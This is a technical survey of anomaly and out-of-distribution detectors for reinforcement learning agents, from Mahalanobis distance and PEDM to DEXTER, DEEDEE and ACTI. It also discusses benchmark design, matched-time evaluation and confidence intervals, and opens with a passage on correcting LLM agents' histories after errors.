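Many agents also act on files, databases and accounts, and editing the text does not undo those actions. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points where they had saved a wrong value while filling in a plan. They let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same state with different histories, and measured the share of the next few entries (usually three) that ended up correct. This share was 66% with a truthful note that identified the error and gave the right value, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the right value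 lowered the share from 50% to 44%, even though the history now showed the right value.

The note and the rewritten history differ in source as well as truthfulness, since the note comes from the user and the history appears as the agent's own action. A second experiment avoided this problem by varying both whether the agent's last change to the database had taken effect and whether the message it received reported success or failure. When the change had not taken effect, the agent completed 28% of tasks after a success message and 45% after a failure message. When the change had taken effect, it completed 49% after a success message and 38% after a failure message.

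## Detection scores for observations, transitions and windows

An early warning that conditions have changed is valuable when an agent's errors lead to more errors. The changes a detector can catch depend on whether its anomaly score takes one observation, one transition or a window of consecutive steps as input. Some faults leave every individual observation looking normal, so a score for single observations can't detect them at any threshold.

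### Scores for single observations

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation x is from the average normal observation μ, allowing for how much each variable usually varies and how the variables move together:

z(t) = (x(t) − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x(t) − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal data, and λI adds a small constant to its diagonal to keep the inverse stable. Suppose a robot has two joints whose angles have correlation 0.9, and we measure each angle in standard deviations from its average. With λ = 0, a reading of (2, 2) scores 4.2 and a reading of (2, −2) scores 80. Each angle is equally unusual in both readings, but the two angles almost never deviate this far in opposite directions.

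The formula treats the normal data as one elliptical cloud, which is wrong for a gripper that is always either open or closed. The average position is half open, so a half-open gripper gets the lowest possible score. A kernel density estimate avoids this by placing a small bump K of width h on each of the n normal observations xᵢ and adding up the bumps:

p(x) = (1 / (n × hᵈ)) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h), with score z(t) = −log(p(x(t)) + ε)

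where d is the number of variables and ε is a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. This works poorly with many variables. Splitting each of the simulated Ant's 105 variables into just two halves already gives about 4 × 10³¹ combinations, so even a normal observation may have no close neighbour in the data.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an observation x with one function, f, and reconstructs it with another, g. The score is the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − g(f(x))‖². A network trained only on normal data should reconstruct normal observations best, but Mittag and colleagues warn that a flexible network can also reconstruct some abnormal observations accurately.

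All three scores depend only on the current observation. If the Ant's readings start to arrive ten steps late, the scores are the usual ones shifted by half a second, because the reading at step 300 is the true reading from step 290 and gets the same score. A sensor array that freezes on a normal reading repeats that reading's score indefinitely. Shuffling all the observations of a normal walk only reorders the scores, even though no robot could move that way.

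Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on faults in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight observed variables and four possible actions. They computed AUROC by comparing scores after each fault with normal scores from the same time steps. In one test, they shuffled the values of some variables across time, which leaves each variable's distribution unchanged. A detector that computes statistics over a window of steps reached an AUROC of 0.999. In another test, they replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. The window detector reached an AUROC of only 0.53, and the best of the eight, which models transitions, reached 0.70.

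Scores for single observations do well when the values themselves become unusual. When Mittag and colleagues abruptly shifted and spread out the readings, kernel density scored 0.997 and Mahalanobis distance 0.98. Kernel density was also the best of the eight methods, at 0.92, when an actuator kept repeating one engine command. It ignores actions, but it detects the fault because the repeated command soon sends the lander to places it does not normally visit.

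Short phases of a task cause false alarms because they contribute few observations to the normal data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) found this in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object. In both tasks, the machine moves briefly from its starting position to a stable one and stays there. An anomaly score based on Gaussian density was often higher in this normal opening phase than after a small disturbance later in the episode. The score's AUROC was 0.27 in CartPole and 0.23 in Pusher, far below chance.

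### Predicting the next observation

A detector can also learn how the machine normally moves and measure how far each new observation is from the prediction. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, did this with RIQN, a recurrent implicit quantile network. "Recurrent" means that the network has an internal memory of earlier observations. "Quantile" refers to the training method, which lets it produce samples of the possible next values instead of a single guess. Five such networks each draw eight samples, and the score is the average distance between these 40 predictions ôᵢ and the actual observation o:

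A(t) = (1/40) × Σ |o(t) − ôᵢ(t)|

where |·| adds up the absolute differences over all variables. Memory helped. When Danesh and Fern removed it and gave the network a fixed window of past observations instead, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 in one environment and from 0.87 to 0.80 in another.

RIQN and three other predictors were tested in seven environments. Averaged over the four predictors, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults such as noise or a reading stuck at zero. It was between 0.77 and 0.83 for changes to the environment itself, such as wind or different gravity.

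Slow sensor drift was harder to detect than the other sensor faults when RIQN predicted only one step ahead. If a sensor's error grows by 0.01 per step, a prediction of the next reading is off by only about 0.01, because it starts from readings that already contain most of the error. A prediction made 20 steps earlier is off by about 0.2. Predicting further ahead, which RIQN does by using its own samples as input, considerably improved its detection of drift but made a sensor stuck at zero harder to detect.

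Danesh and Fern raised alarms using a rule that accumulates scores over time. RIQN's alarms came an average of three to seven steps after the change, but 7% to 17% of normal steps also set off alarms. They say practical use would require a false alarm rate orders of magnitude lower.

### Including the action

RIQN predicts from observations alone, so it cannot tell whether the machine moved oddly because the agent chose an unusual action or because an ordinary action had an unusual effect. Haider and colleagues include the action in their detector, PEDM (Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model). It works in three steps:

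1. Five neural networks learn from normal episodes, each from a different random resample of the data. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every variable of the next state.
2. At run time, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, or 1,000 in all.
3. It compares each one with the actual next state and keeps the smallest error.

If ŝᵢ is the i-th prediction and d the number of state variables, the score is

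z(t) = minᵢ (1/d) × Σⱼ (ŝᵢⱼ(t+1) − sⱼ(t+1))²

The minimum is useful when an action has several normal outcomes. If a foot sometimes grips and sometimes slips, most predictions will miss the actual outcome, but one close prediction is enough for a low score. With unlimited samples, one prediction would eventually land close to any outcome, including an abnormal one, but Haider and colleagues did not see this happen with 1,000 samples.

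They also tried using the variance of the predictions as the score, which gave an AUROC of 0.70 on HalfCheetah, compared with 0.93 for the minimum error. They suspect that the networks often make similar mistakes with high confidence in unfamiliar states. Mittag and colleagues found a similar gap on LunarLander, where using disagreement between models as the score gave an average AUROC of 0.72 over nine faults, compared with 0.87 for PEDM.

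PEDM is most useful when a good policy keeps performing well despite a fault, which makes the fault hard to notice. Haider and colleagues tested severe disturbances, such as large changes in the robot's mass or in the strength of its actions. In CartPole, the policy compensated so well that its average reward fell by only 2%. The cart and pole mostly stayed in familiar states, but the policy's actions no longer had their usual effects. PEDM's AUROC was 0.96, and the best of the eight other detectors reached 0.65. Across four environments, PEDM's AUROC for severe disturbances ranged from 0.85 to 0.96.

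PEDM's AUROC was close to chance, between 0.47 and 0.58, when the disturbance changed a parameter by only 1%. Haider and colleagues regard this as tolerable because such changes hardly affected the reward. PEDM detected sudden sensor noise almost perfectly but was weak on slow sensor drift, with an AUROC of 0.57 in CartPole and 0.65 in HalfCheetah. The drift also reduced the policy's reward only slightly, so it might not matter unless it continued for longer than an episode.

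On LunarLander, detection depended on the size and timing of the fault. PEDM scored 0.61 when Mittag and colleagues made every change of state 15% larger than normal, and 0.93 when they made it 120% larger. A fault that enlarged the changes only while the main engine was firing was much harder to detect. PEDM was still the best of the eight detectors at 0.64, but it raised no alarm before any of the 20 test episodes ended. Many steps after such a fault begins look normal under a one-step model because the main engine is off.

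### A guarantee for unusual transitions

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, propose a formal definition of an OOD transition and a detector with a guaranteed detection rate. By their definition, a transition is OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. With T_train and T_deploy for the two transition distributions, their first condition is

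P(T_train(s′ | s, π(s)) ≠ T_deploy(s′ | s, π(s))) > δ,

where δ is a tolerance. This covers changed environments and also states that the agent has visited too rarely to know what follows. Prashant and colleagues want to flag familiar but inherently unpredictable states too, so they replace it with a condition on the expected next state in training:

P(E_train[s′] ≠ s′) > δ.

When states are continuous, the next state practically never equals its expected value exactly, so this condition, taken literally, holds almost everywhere. The detector instead measures how close the two values are.

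The detector from Prashant and colleagues uses five conditional variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild the next state s′ given the current state s. The reconstruction error should be large if s′ seldom followed s in training. They set the threshold at the δ-quantile of the errors that all five networks make on normal steps. The detector flags a transition if all five of its errors are at or above the threshold. They state that this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ, meaning that the detector flags at least that share of OOD transitions.

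The procedure does not justify that guarantee. All the calibration data are normal, so ranking a new score among them can only give the probability that a normal transition exceeds the threshold. At δ = 0.05, a single network would flag 95% of normal transitions. Requiring all five networks to agree lowers this figure, but to no less than 75%, because each network leaves 5% of normal transitions unflagged, and together these make up at most 25%.

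Any conclusion about abnormal transitions also requires an assumption about their errors, for example that they tend to be at least as large as normal ones. This assumption could fail if a fault made the robot stand still, since a state that barely changes may be easy to reconstruct. Even if it holds, requiring all five networks to agree reduces the guarantee from 95% to 75%. The calibration steps are also consecutive, so they are not exchangeable. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false positives, and say that using several networks reduces them.

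The score itself may still be useful. In four simulated tasks, its AUROC for detecting changed environments was between 0.73 and 0.81, which was 1.5 to 11 percentage points above PEDM's. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank transitions, so these results do not test the guarantee.

### Noise that changes only its correlation

A fault can also alter how readings relate over time while leaving one-step prediction errors almost unchanged. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* built a benchmark around this possibility. The paper distinguishes sensory anomalies (such as a smudged camera lens), which change what the agent observes but not how the environment works, from semantic anomalies (such as a stiff joint), which change the transition rule. A hailstorm causes both for a self-driving car, because ice obscures the cameras and makes the road slippery.

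The terms come from image classification, where a semantic shift is a change in the labels. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so a semantic shift there is a change in the transition rule. A sensory anomaly can still change where the agent goes, because the policy acts on the faulty readings. Sensor faults reduced the Ant's reward by about a third in Danesh and Fern's tests.

The benchmark has three kinds of test environment:

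- **ARTS** (Autoregressive Time Series): the observation is a single number that contains only noise.
- **ARNO** (Autoregressive Noised Observation): the noise is added to what the agent observes after each transition, which makes it a sensory anomaly.
- **ARNS** (Autoregressive Noised State): the noise is added to the state before each transition, which makes it a semantic anomaly.

The noise is independent from step to step at first, then becomes autoregressive at a random time and stays so until the episode ends. With one-step correlation, each value Y(t) is φ times Y(t−1) plus a new random amount. With two-step correlation, Y(t−2) replaces Y(t−1), so each value is related to the one two steps earlier but not to the one just before it. The size of the noise stays the same. In ARNO and ARNS, the policy has already trained with independent noise of that size, which reduces its reward by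 about 1%, 25% or 50%, depending on the noise level. A detector therefore has to identify the new correlation, because the presence of noise is normal.

ARTS shows most clearly why one-step prediction fails. Suppose the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. While the noise is independent, the best prediction of the next value is 0, and the expected squared error is 1. After the noise becomes correlated, a model trained on independent noise still predicts 0, and its expected squared error is still 1 because the variance hasn't changed. The correlation appears only in products of neighbouring values, Y(t) × Y(t−1), whose average rises from 0 to φ. PEDM's AUROC in ARTS was 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step correlation.

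PEDM did much better in the ARNO tests with one-step correlation in Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. It scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on these, but only 0.50 or 0.51 on two-step correlation in the same environment. This fits how the model works, since it predicts each observation from the one before. It can therefore react to a changed relation between neighbouring observations, but two-step correlation leaves neighbouring noise values unrelated.

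### DEXTER and time-series features

To detect such patterns, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* introduces DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations). For each state variable, DEXTER computes 794 features from the last ten values. They include the minimum and median, the number of peaks, autocorrelations at several lags and measures of how strongly the values oscillate at different frequencies. DEXTER uses many kinds of features so that detection does not depend on knowing the fault in advance.

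An isolation forest, which is a collection of random trees, then scores the features. Each tree repeatedly splits the training data at random values of randomly chosen features, and unusual points tend to end up alone after few splits. For example, if one value of a feature is 9 and the rest are between 1 and 2, a random split between 1 and 9 isolates the 9 with probability 7/8. DEXTER trains one forest per state variable on normal windows and averages the scores over the variables.

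The comparison included PEDM and two statistical changepoint detectors, which look for the moment when a data stream's distribution changes. The table gives AUROC averaged over both kinds of correlation and, except in ARTS, three noise levels. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing upwards. OCD is one of the changepoint detectors, and the other had similar averages except in ARTS, where it scored 0.64.

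| Test | OCD | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| ARNO, CartPole | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| ARNO, Acrobot | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| ARNO, Reacher | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| ARNS, CartPole | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| ARNS, Reacher | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

DEXTER was the best detector in 30 of the 32 individual tests. The changepoint detectors mainly detect changes in the mean. The long-run mean of the correlated noise doesn't change, but the noise can stay on one side of zero for many steps, which probably explains why OCD did fairly well in the simpler environments. In Reacher, both changepoint detectors usually raised an alarm almost as soon as the episode began.

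These AUROC figures are two-sided. If abnormal steps scored lower than normal ones, giving an AUROC of 0.27, the paper would report 0.73. An alarm that sounds only for high scores could not use that separation. The convention also makes the figures hard to compare with those of Haider and colleagues, which can fall below 0.5.

DEXTER performed less well on large, abrupt faults. On the severe disturbances that Haider and colleagues designed, it scored between 0.55 and 0.71 in CartPole, while PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00. But in the tests by Prashant and colleagues, DEXTER detected random perturbations of the agent's actions better than both PEDM and their own detector in three of four environments.

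### DEEDEE and what the benchmarks measure

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 features with two. Their abstract describes these as the mean over an episode and a similarity to a summary of the training data. The method section instead computes both from a ten-step window. One feature is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

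k = s × exp(−D/σ²), where D = Σ (latest value − earlier value)²

and s and σ are constants. As in DEXTER, an isolation forest scores the features of each variable, and the detector averages the results.

On CartPole and Reacher, DEEDEE had a higher average AUROC than DEXTER, at 0.86 versus 0.81 in ARNO and 0.79 versus 0.70 in ARNS. Training on 45 episodes took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER, which matches the paper's claim of about 600 times less compute. In ARNO, the similarity feature alone averaged 0.82, about the same as all of DEXTER's features. In ARNS, either of DEEDEE's features alone did better than DEXTER on average.

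Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why features that make no explicit use of time can detect correlated noise. Some arithmetic suggests an answer, at least for pure noise with variance 1 and φ = 0.95:

| Noise | Standard deviation of the ten-step mean | Expected value of D |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.32 | 18 |
| One-step correlation | 0.92 | 3.9 |
| Two-step correlation | 0.68 | 11 |

Correlation spreads out the window means because correlated values cancel less than independent ones when averaged. It also keeps values close to the latest one, which makes D smaller. Both features therefore respond to correlation, but less when it is two-step. DEEDEE's AUROC was lower for two-step correlation at every noise level in both ARNO environments.

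DEEDEE's success therefore reflects the benchmark at least as much as the detector. The new noise is strongly correlated, so it changes almost any statistic that combines several neighbouring values. This success does not show that two features are enough to detect real faults. If someone swapped the cables of two sensors on legs that move similarly, each sensor's readings would still look normal. DEEDEE and DEXTER could easily miss the swap because both score the variables separately. Neither paper tests noise that is correlated across variables.

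DEEDEE did less well on the older benchmark, which uses the disturbances of Haider and colleagues. It was slightly worse than DEXTER on average. On four of the five severe disturbances in Reacher, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72.

The older benchmark also gives reason to doubt what some of the scores measure. In Pusher, DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for nine of ten disturbances, whether they were minor or severe. In the 2024 comparison, DEXTER scored higher on the minor version of a disturbance than on the severe version in nine of ten cases, although a detector that reacts to the disturbance should score higher on the severe version.

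One possible explanation is that every disturbance lasts until the end of the episode, so abnormal steps come later on average than normal ones. A score that only rises with time would also separate them. If the onset is equally likely at any step, using the step number as the score gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83, when steps from many episodes are pooled.

### Window length and delay

A longer window makes weak patterns easier to detect. For independent noise, the autocorrelation estimated from n steps has a standard error of about 1/√n. If a fault creates an autocorrelation of 0.3, a ten-step window cannot reliably distinguish it from zero, because the standard error is 0.32. With 100 steps, the standard error falls to 0.1, which is small enough to detect the fault. But a longer window also takes longer to fill with steps from after the fault. For the Ant, 100 steps take five seconds,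 while ten take half a second.

Brief faults are harder to detect in a long window. Suppose a sensor reads five standard deviations too high for three steps. This raises the mean of a ten-step window by 1.5 standard deviations, which is 4.7 times the standard error if readings are independent. It raises the mean of a 100-step window by only 0.15 standard deviations, or 1.5 times the standard error.

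PEDM and DEXTER show the same tradeoff when both add up scores over time. After a severe disturbance in CartPole, PEDM raised an alarm within one to three steps on average. DEXTER took at least 50 steps, and for one type of disturbance it raised no alarm before the episode ended. In ARTS, DEXTER detected the correlated noise after 20 to 28 steps, while PEDM never detected it. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* suggests using both kinds of detector together. If each has a false alarm rate of 1% per episode, the pair has a rate of at most 2%.

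A detector's alarm threshold can delay detection, as can its window length. On LunarLander, the window detector raised its first alarm 49 steps after a fault began on average, whereas PEDM took 272 of the 334 remaining steps, even though it needs only one transition to compute a score. Mittag and colleagues attribute PEDM's delay to its threshold, which they set at the highest score on held-out normal data. When they enlarged every change of state, the two detectors had similar AUROCs, 0.90 for the window detector and 0.93 for PEDM, but their first alarms came after 27 and 297 steps, respectively.

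A longer window also cannot detect every fault that a short one misses. If all readings arrive ten steps late, a window filled with late readings contains exactly what it would have contained ten steps earlier without the delay. Any score computed from those readings alone then returns to normal, however long the window. Detecting the delay requires data that is not late, such as the agent's own actions. PEDM compares readings with actions, which probably explains why it did best on this fault. But LunarLander has only four actions, and when the current action is the same as the one ten steps earlier, a late transition looks normal.

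## Comparing detectors whose scores drift during an episode

Many detectors give higher scores later in an episode, even when nothing has gone wrong. A model that predicts the next state, for instance, often makes larger errors when the robot touches something or nears the end of its task. This drift distorts comparisons between detectors, because many published AUROC figures come from comparing the steps after a fault with earlier steps of the same run. In 2021, for example, Danesh and Fern introduced a fault at a random step, labelled the steps before it normal and the steps after it abnormal, computed an AUROC for each run and averaged the results. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* used the same labels in 2024, as did Aljaafari and colleagues in 2025.

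A score equal to the step number divided by 100 has a perfect AUROC of 1.0 within a single run, wherever the fault begins, even though it contains no information about the fault. Downward drift hides real detections, which probably explains why the Gaussian density score that Haider and colleagues tested did worse than chance in CartPole.

### Matched-time comparison

OOD-RL-Bench, a July 2026 benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, compares each faulty run with a clean twin that has the same policy and random seed but no fault. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) gives the example of a 500-step episode with a fault at step 167. The older method compares the scores after step 167 with those up to step 167. Matched-time comparison instead compares the faulty run's score at step 300 with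 the clean twin's score at the same step. The step-number score is 3.0 in both runs. Its AUROC over all the steps after the onset is 0.5, which is correct for a useless detector.

The benchmark creates sensor faults by editing the recorded observations of a clean run, so the twin runs differ only in the edit. Engine and dynamics faults must be applied while the simulation is running, so the twins diverge after the onset. By step 300, the clean spacecraft may be on the ground while the faulty one is still in the air. The twins are then in different states at the same time step, so a detector gets credit for reacting to any consequence of the fault, even an indirect one.

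Drift no longer creates false detections under this method, but it can still lower a detector's AUROC. Suppose a fault adds 0.5 to the step-number score, so that the faulty run scores higher than the clean one at every step after the onset (3.5 against 3.0 at step 300, for example). The AUROC is still only about 0.64, because it compares every abnormal score with every normal one, including step 200 of the faulty run (2.5) with step 400 of the clean run (4.0). A detector therefore gains from removing the drift from its own scores.

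Matching times changed the July results most for a detector based on Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby paths of a system separate. The detector finds the stretch of normal data most similar to the current one and scores how fast the two move apart. Over nine faults in LunarLander, its average AUROC was 0.90 under the older method, compared with 0.94 for PEDM, which scores errors in predicting the next state. With matched times, the Lyapunov detector fell to 0.54, close to chance, and PEDM fell to 0.87.

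Mittag and colleagues also labelled the later part of fault-free runs as abnormal. On these false labels, the Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.81, so most of its apparent success did not depend on a fault. Five other detectors, including PEDM and Mahalanobis distance, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. Kernel density had 0.38, so the older evaluation method would have understated its ability.

One could also subtract the AUROC on clean runs from the original AUROC and add 0.5. This gives 0.59 for the Lyapunov detector, but it penalises good detectors too heavily. A detector with an AUROC of 0.67 on clean runs could score at most 0.83, even if it ranked every abnormal step above every normal one. Mittag and colleagues use this adjustment only as a diagnostic.

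Matched-time comparison requires a simulator that can repeat a run with the same seed. It can be used to rank detectors before deployment, but not on a robot in use, which has no matching clean run for comparison.

### The ACTI score

The July results came from one policy in one environment. Mittag and colleagues then ran a larger study to test a new detector, ACTI (Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility). A large prediction error can mean that something is wrong or only that the moment is hard to predict, and ACTI is designed to distinguish the two. A model that predicts backwards in time might find the same moments hard, so comparing it with a forward model could cancel the shared difficulty and leave the effect of the fault.

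The score takes three steps to compute:

1. **Forward and backward likelihoods.** One neural network predicts the change from state s(t) to s(t+1), given s(t) and the action a(t). Another predicts the reverse change, given s(t+1) and the same action. Treating their errors as Gaussian turns each prediction into a likelihood, q_f for the forward model and q_r for the backward one. The detector takes the difference of the logarithms: i(t) = log q_f(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)) − log q_r(s(t) | s(t+1), a(t)).
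2. **Calibration per timestep.** From separate clean runs, the detector learns the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of this difference at each timestep. It then computes z(t) = |i(t) − μ(t)| / σ(t).
3. **Averaging.** The final score is the average of the latest 20 values of z, or of all of them if there are fewer than 20.

If clean runs have a mean difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at step 300, differences of 3.5 and 0.5 both give z = 3. The absolute value is needed because a fault can move the difference either way. On a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, the absolute version had an AUROC of 0.92, while the signed difference and its negative had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.55.

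Calibration per timestep assumes that step 300 falls at roughly the same stage of the task in every run, which is less plausible when the task's phases vary in length. The study calibrated on 20 clean runs, so each σ(t) is estimated from 20 values and would typically be off by about 16% even if those values were normally distributed.

The idea of comparing the two directions came from statistical physics, which relates the probabilities of a path and its reversal to entropy production. Mittag and colleagues treat ACTI purely as a detection score and do not claim that it measures entropy.

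### Fault sizes fixed in advance

The six environments were LunarLander, Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Ant, Breakout and Humanoid. Runs lasted 500 steps in LunarLander and Acrobot and 1,000 in the others, and every fault began a third of the way through. The fifteen detectors were ACTI, three related designs and eleven existing methods.

A researcher who chooses the size of a fault after seeing the detectors' scores can favour one detector, even unintentionally. Mittag and colleagues therefore chose the sizes before running any detector. They measured how much each fault changed the recorded runs, for example how far the states moved from those in the matching fault-free run. They set five levels at roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect each fault could produce in each environment.

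This procedure excluded many cases. In some, a more severe setting had a smaller effect, and in others the simulation became unstable. Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 qualified. Only four faults qualified in all six environments:

- random noise on every sensor;
- sensor readings that randomly drop to zero;
- a sudden shift and spread of all the readings;
- a stuck actuator.

The main results cover only these four shared faults. The original plan required at least six, but the researchers lowered the minimum to four after seeing which faults qualified and before testing any detector.

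The precaution mattered because ACTI's lead over PEDM depends strongly on fault size. At the weakest level, ACTI's AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for PEDM. At the strongest levels, the gap was only 0.01 to 0.02. Testing only weak or only strong faults would have hidden this variation.

### The policy as the unit of replication

Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment and kept all of them, regardless of how well they performed. For each policy, they recorded new runs, refitted the detectors and set new thresholds. They treated each policy as a single observation when calculating confidence intervals.

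The alternative would be to count each timestep as an independent sample. In a 1,000-step environment, 20 test runs with 667 steps after the onset give each policy 13,340 abnormal steps per fault and level, and ten policies supply more than 130,000. But all the steps from one policy share its gait and the detectors fitted to its data, so a detector that happens to suit that gait will do well on thousands of steps at once. If this gives any two steps from the same policy a correlation of just 0.01, the formula for a shared component makes the true standard error √(1 + 13,339 × 0.01) ≈ 11.6 times the one that assumes independence. Longer runs would increase this ratio.

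The same effect appears in other fields. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) discusses language model tests that have several questions about the same passage. Accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), a study of how long code survives in software projects, confidence intervals became 2.4 to 19 times as wide when the analysis stopped treating lines from the same project as independent.

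In simulations, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that when there are few groups, standard formulas give accurate intervals only if both the sample size and the degrees of freedom are correct. For the average of ten policies, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, instead of the usual 1.96.

Mittag and colleagues compared two detectors by taking the difference between their results for each policy, which removes much of the variation caused by some policies being harder to monitor than others. If the detectors are equally good, each difference is as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed average. With ten policies in one environment, the smallest possible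 two-sided p-value is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, however many steps the runs contain. Pooling all 60 policies allows much smaller values.

The intervals therefore describe what to expect from newly trained policies in these six environments. They don't cover new environments or new kinds of fault. The July study had only one policy and resampled its episodes, so its intervals apply even more narrowly.

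### Results of the ACTI study

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors, with results averaged over the four shared faults, the five levels and the six environments. The false alarm column is the share of clean steps that exceed a threshold low enough to catch 95% of abnormal steps. The delay is measured with a different threshold, which about 5% of clean steps exceed.

| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | False alarms per clean step | Delay in steps |
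|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Lyapunov detector | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 |

ACTI had the highest AUROC, leading PEDM by 0.041 (95% interval 0.037 to 0.044). The lead was largest on Breakout (0.909 against 0.805) and smallest on Humanoid (0.988 against 0.981). ACTI took about 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, compared with 222 for PEDM and about 18,000 for DEXTER.

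The delays are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flagged a random 5% of steps would raise its first alarm an average of 19 steps after the onset. Some of the early alarms in the table could therefore be coincidences. Clustered alarms are less likely to fall soon after the onset by chance, which is one reason a detector's average delay can be much longer than 19 steps.

Mittag and colleagues repeated the test with false labels on clean runs, and eight of the fifteen detectors reported a fault that did not exist. These included PEDM and ACTI, even though ACTI is calibrated per timestep. DEXTER did not report a fault, which weakens the suspicion that drift explains its nearly constant AUROC in Pusher, but Pusher was not one of the six environments.

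A second check tested whether the matched comparison still measures a real difference between faulty and clean runs. The researchers divided each faulty run and its clean twin into blocks of 25 steps, then randomly swapped the labels "faulty" and "clean" block by block. This keeps neighbouring steps together, so the check does not treat them as independent. For all fifteen detectors, the AUROC was significantly higher with the original labels than with the swapped ones.

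### Which parts of ACTI help

In a pilot study with one policy and the older before-and-after comparison, including the action raised AUROC by 0.09. In the main study the gain was only 0.010, with an interval of 0.008 to 0.011. The main study changed both the comparison and the number of policies, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from either change. Mittag and colleagues suggest that the gain is small because their policies nearly always take the same action in the same state, so the state already provides most of the information the action would add.

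The average also does not show how much actions helped when LunarLander's observations arrived late, a fault that did not qualify everywhere. In that case, ACTI had an AUROC of about 0.68, while the version without actions had only 0.52.

The backward model, which gave ACTI its name, had no demonstrated benefit. A version with only the forward model and the same calibration and averaging had an AUROC 0.002 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. It also raised alarms about two steps sooner, a statistically significant difference. The backward model may not help because calibration per timestep already removes the difficulty it was meant to cancel, or because both networks learn from the same transitions and so make related errors. The subtraction could also cancel part of the fault's signal, because an abnormal jump makes both predictions wrong. Mittag and colleagues recommend the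 forward-only version and acknowledge that, without this comparison, they would have credited ACTI's success to the wrong component.

Averaging over 20 steps helped most. At the middle fault level, it raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. To see why AUROC rose, suppose that z averages 0.8 on clean runs with a standard deviation of 0.6, as it would if i(t) were normally distributed. A fault that raises the average to 1.4 shifts a single value by one standard deviation. If the values are independent, it shifts a 20-step average by about 4.5 of the average's standard deviations. Real values are correlated, so the gain is smaller.

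The gain from averaging is about as large as ACTI's lead over PEDM, although the two figures cover different fault levels. The study includes no results for PEDM with the same averaging, so ACTI's lead may come more from smoothing than from a better model of the robot. Calibrating each timestep separately, instead of using one mean and standard deviation for the whole run, added 0.009 to AUROC and shortened the delay by 16 steps.

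### Autocorrelated noise remains untested

None of the four shared faults is autocorrelated noise. The study's sensor noise and the readings that drop to zero are both independent from step to step. DEXTER's advantage over PEDM was in detecting noise that becomes correlated over time without becoming larger, so its fifth-highest AUROC in the table does not show whether time-series features are better for detecting such noise.

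DEXTER's original results used the before-and-after comparison. This is not a problem in ARTS, the test in which the observation contains only noise, because the noise has the same distribution at every step before the fault, so the scores should not drift. The scores could drift in the tests that add noise to a moving robot.

For pure noise, some arithmetic suggests that ACTI would do badly. Suppose the noise Y has mean 0 and variance 1. Models trained on independent noise expect the unknown value to be 0 in both directions, so

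i(t) = (Y(t)² − Y(t+1)²) / 2,

and z(t) is the absolute value of this. On independent noise, z averages 0.64. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, they are nearly equal and the average falls to 0.20, so the fault would make the robot look more normal than before. With the two-step correlation used in ARTS, neighbouring values remain unrelated and the average stays at 0.64. The forward-only version has a similar weakness, because its score at each step depends only on Y(t+1), whose distribution does not change. Only the spread of its 20-step averages would differ.

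A moving robot's own dynamics could change how the detectors compare. OOD-RL-Bench accepts new fault types, so researchers could test this by adding autocorrelated noise and comparing ACTI and DEXTER on matching episodes with and without it.

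## Accumulating evidence of a change over time

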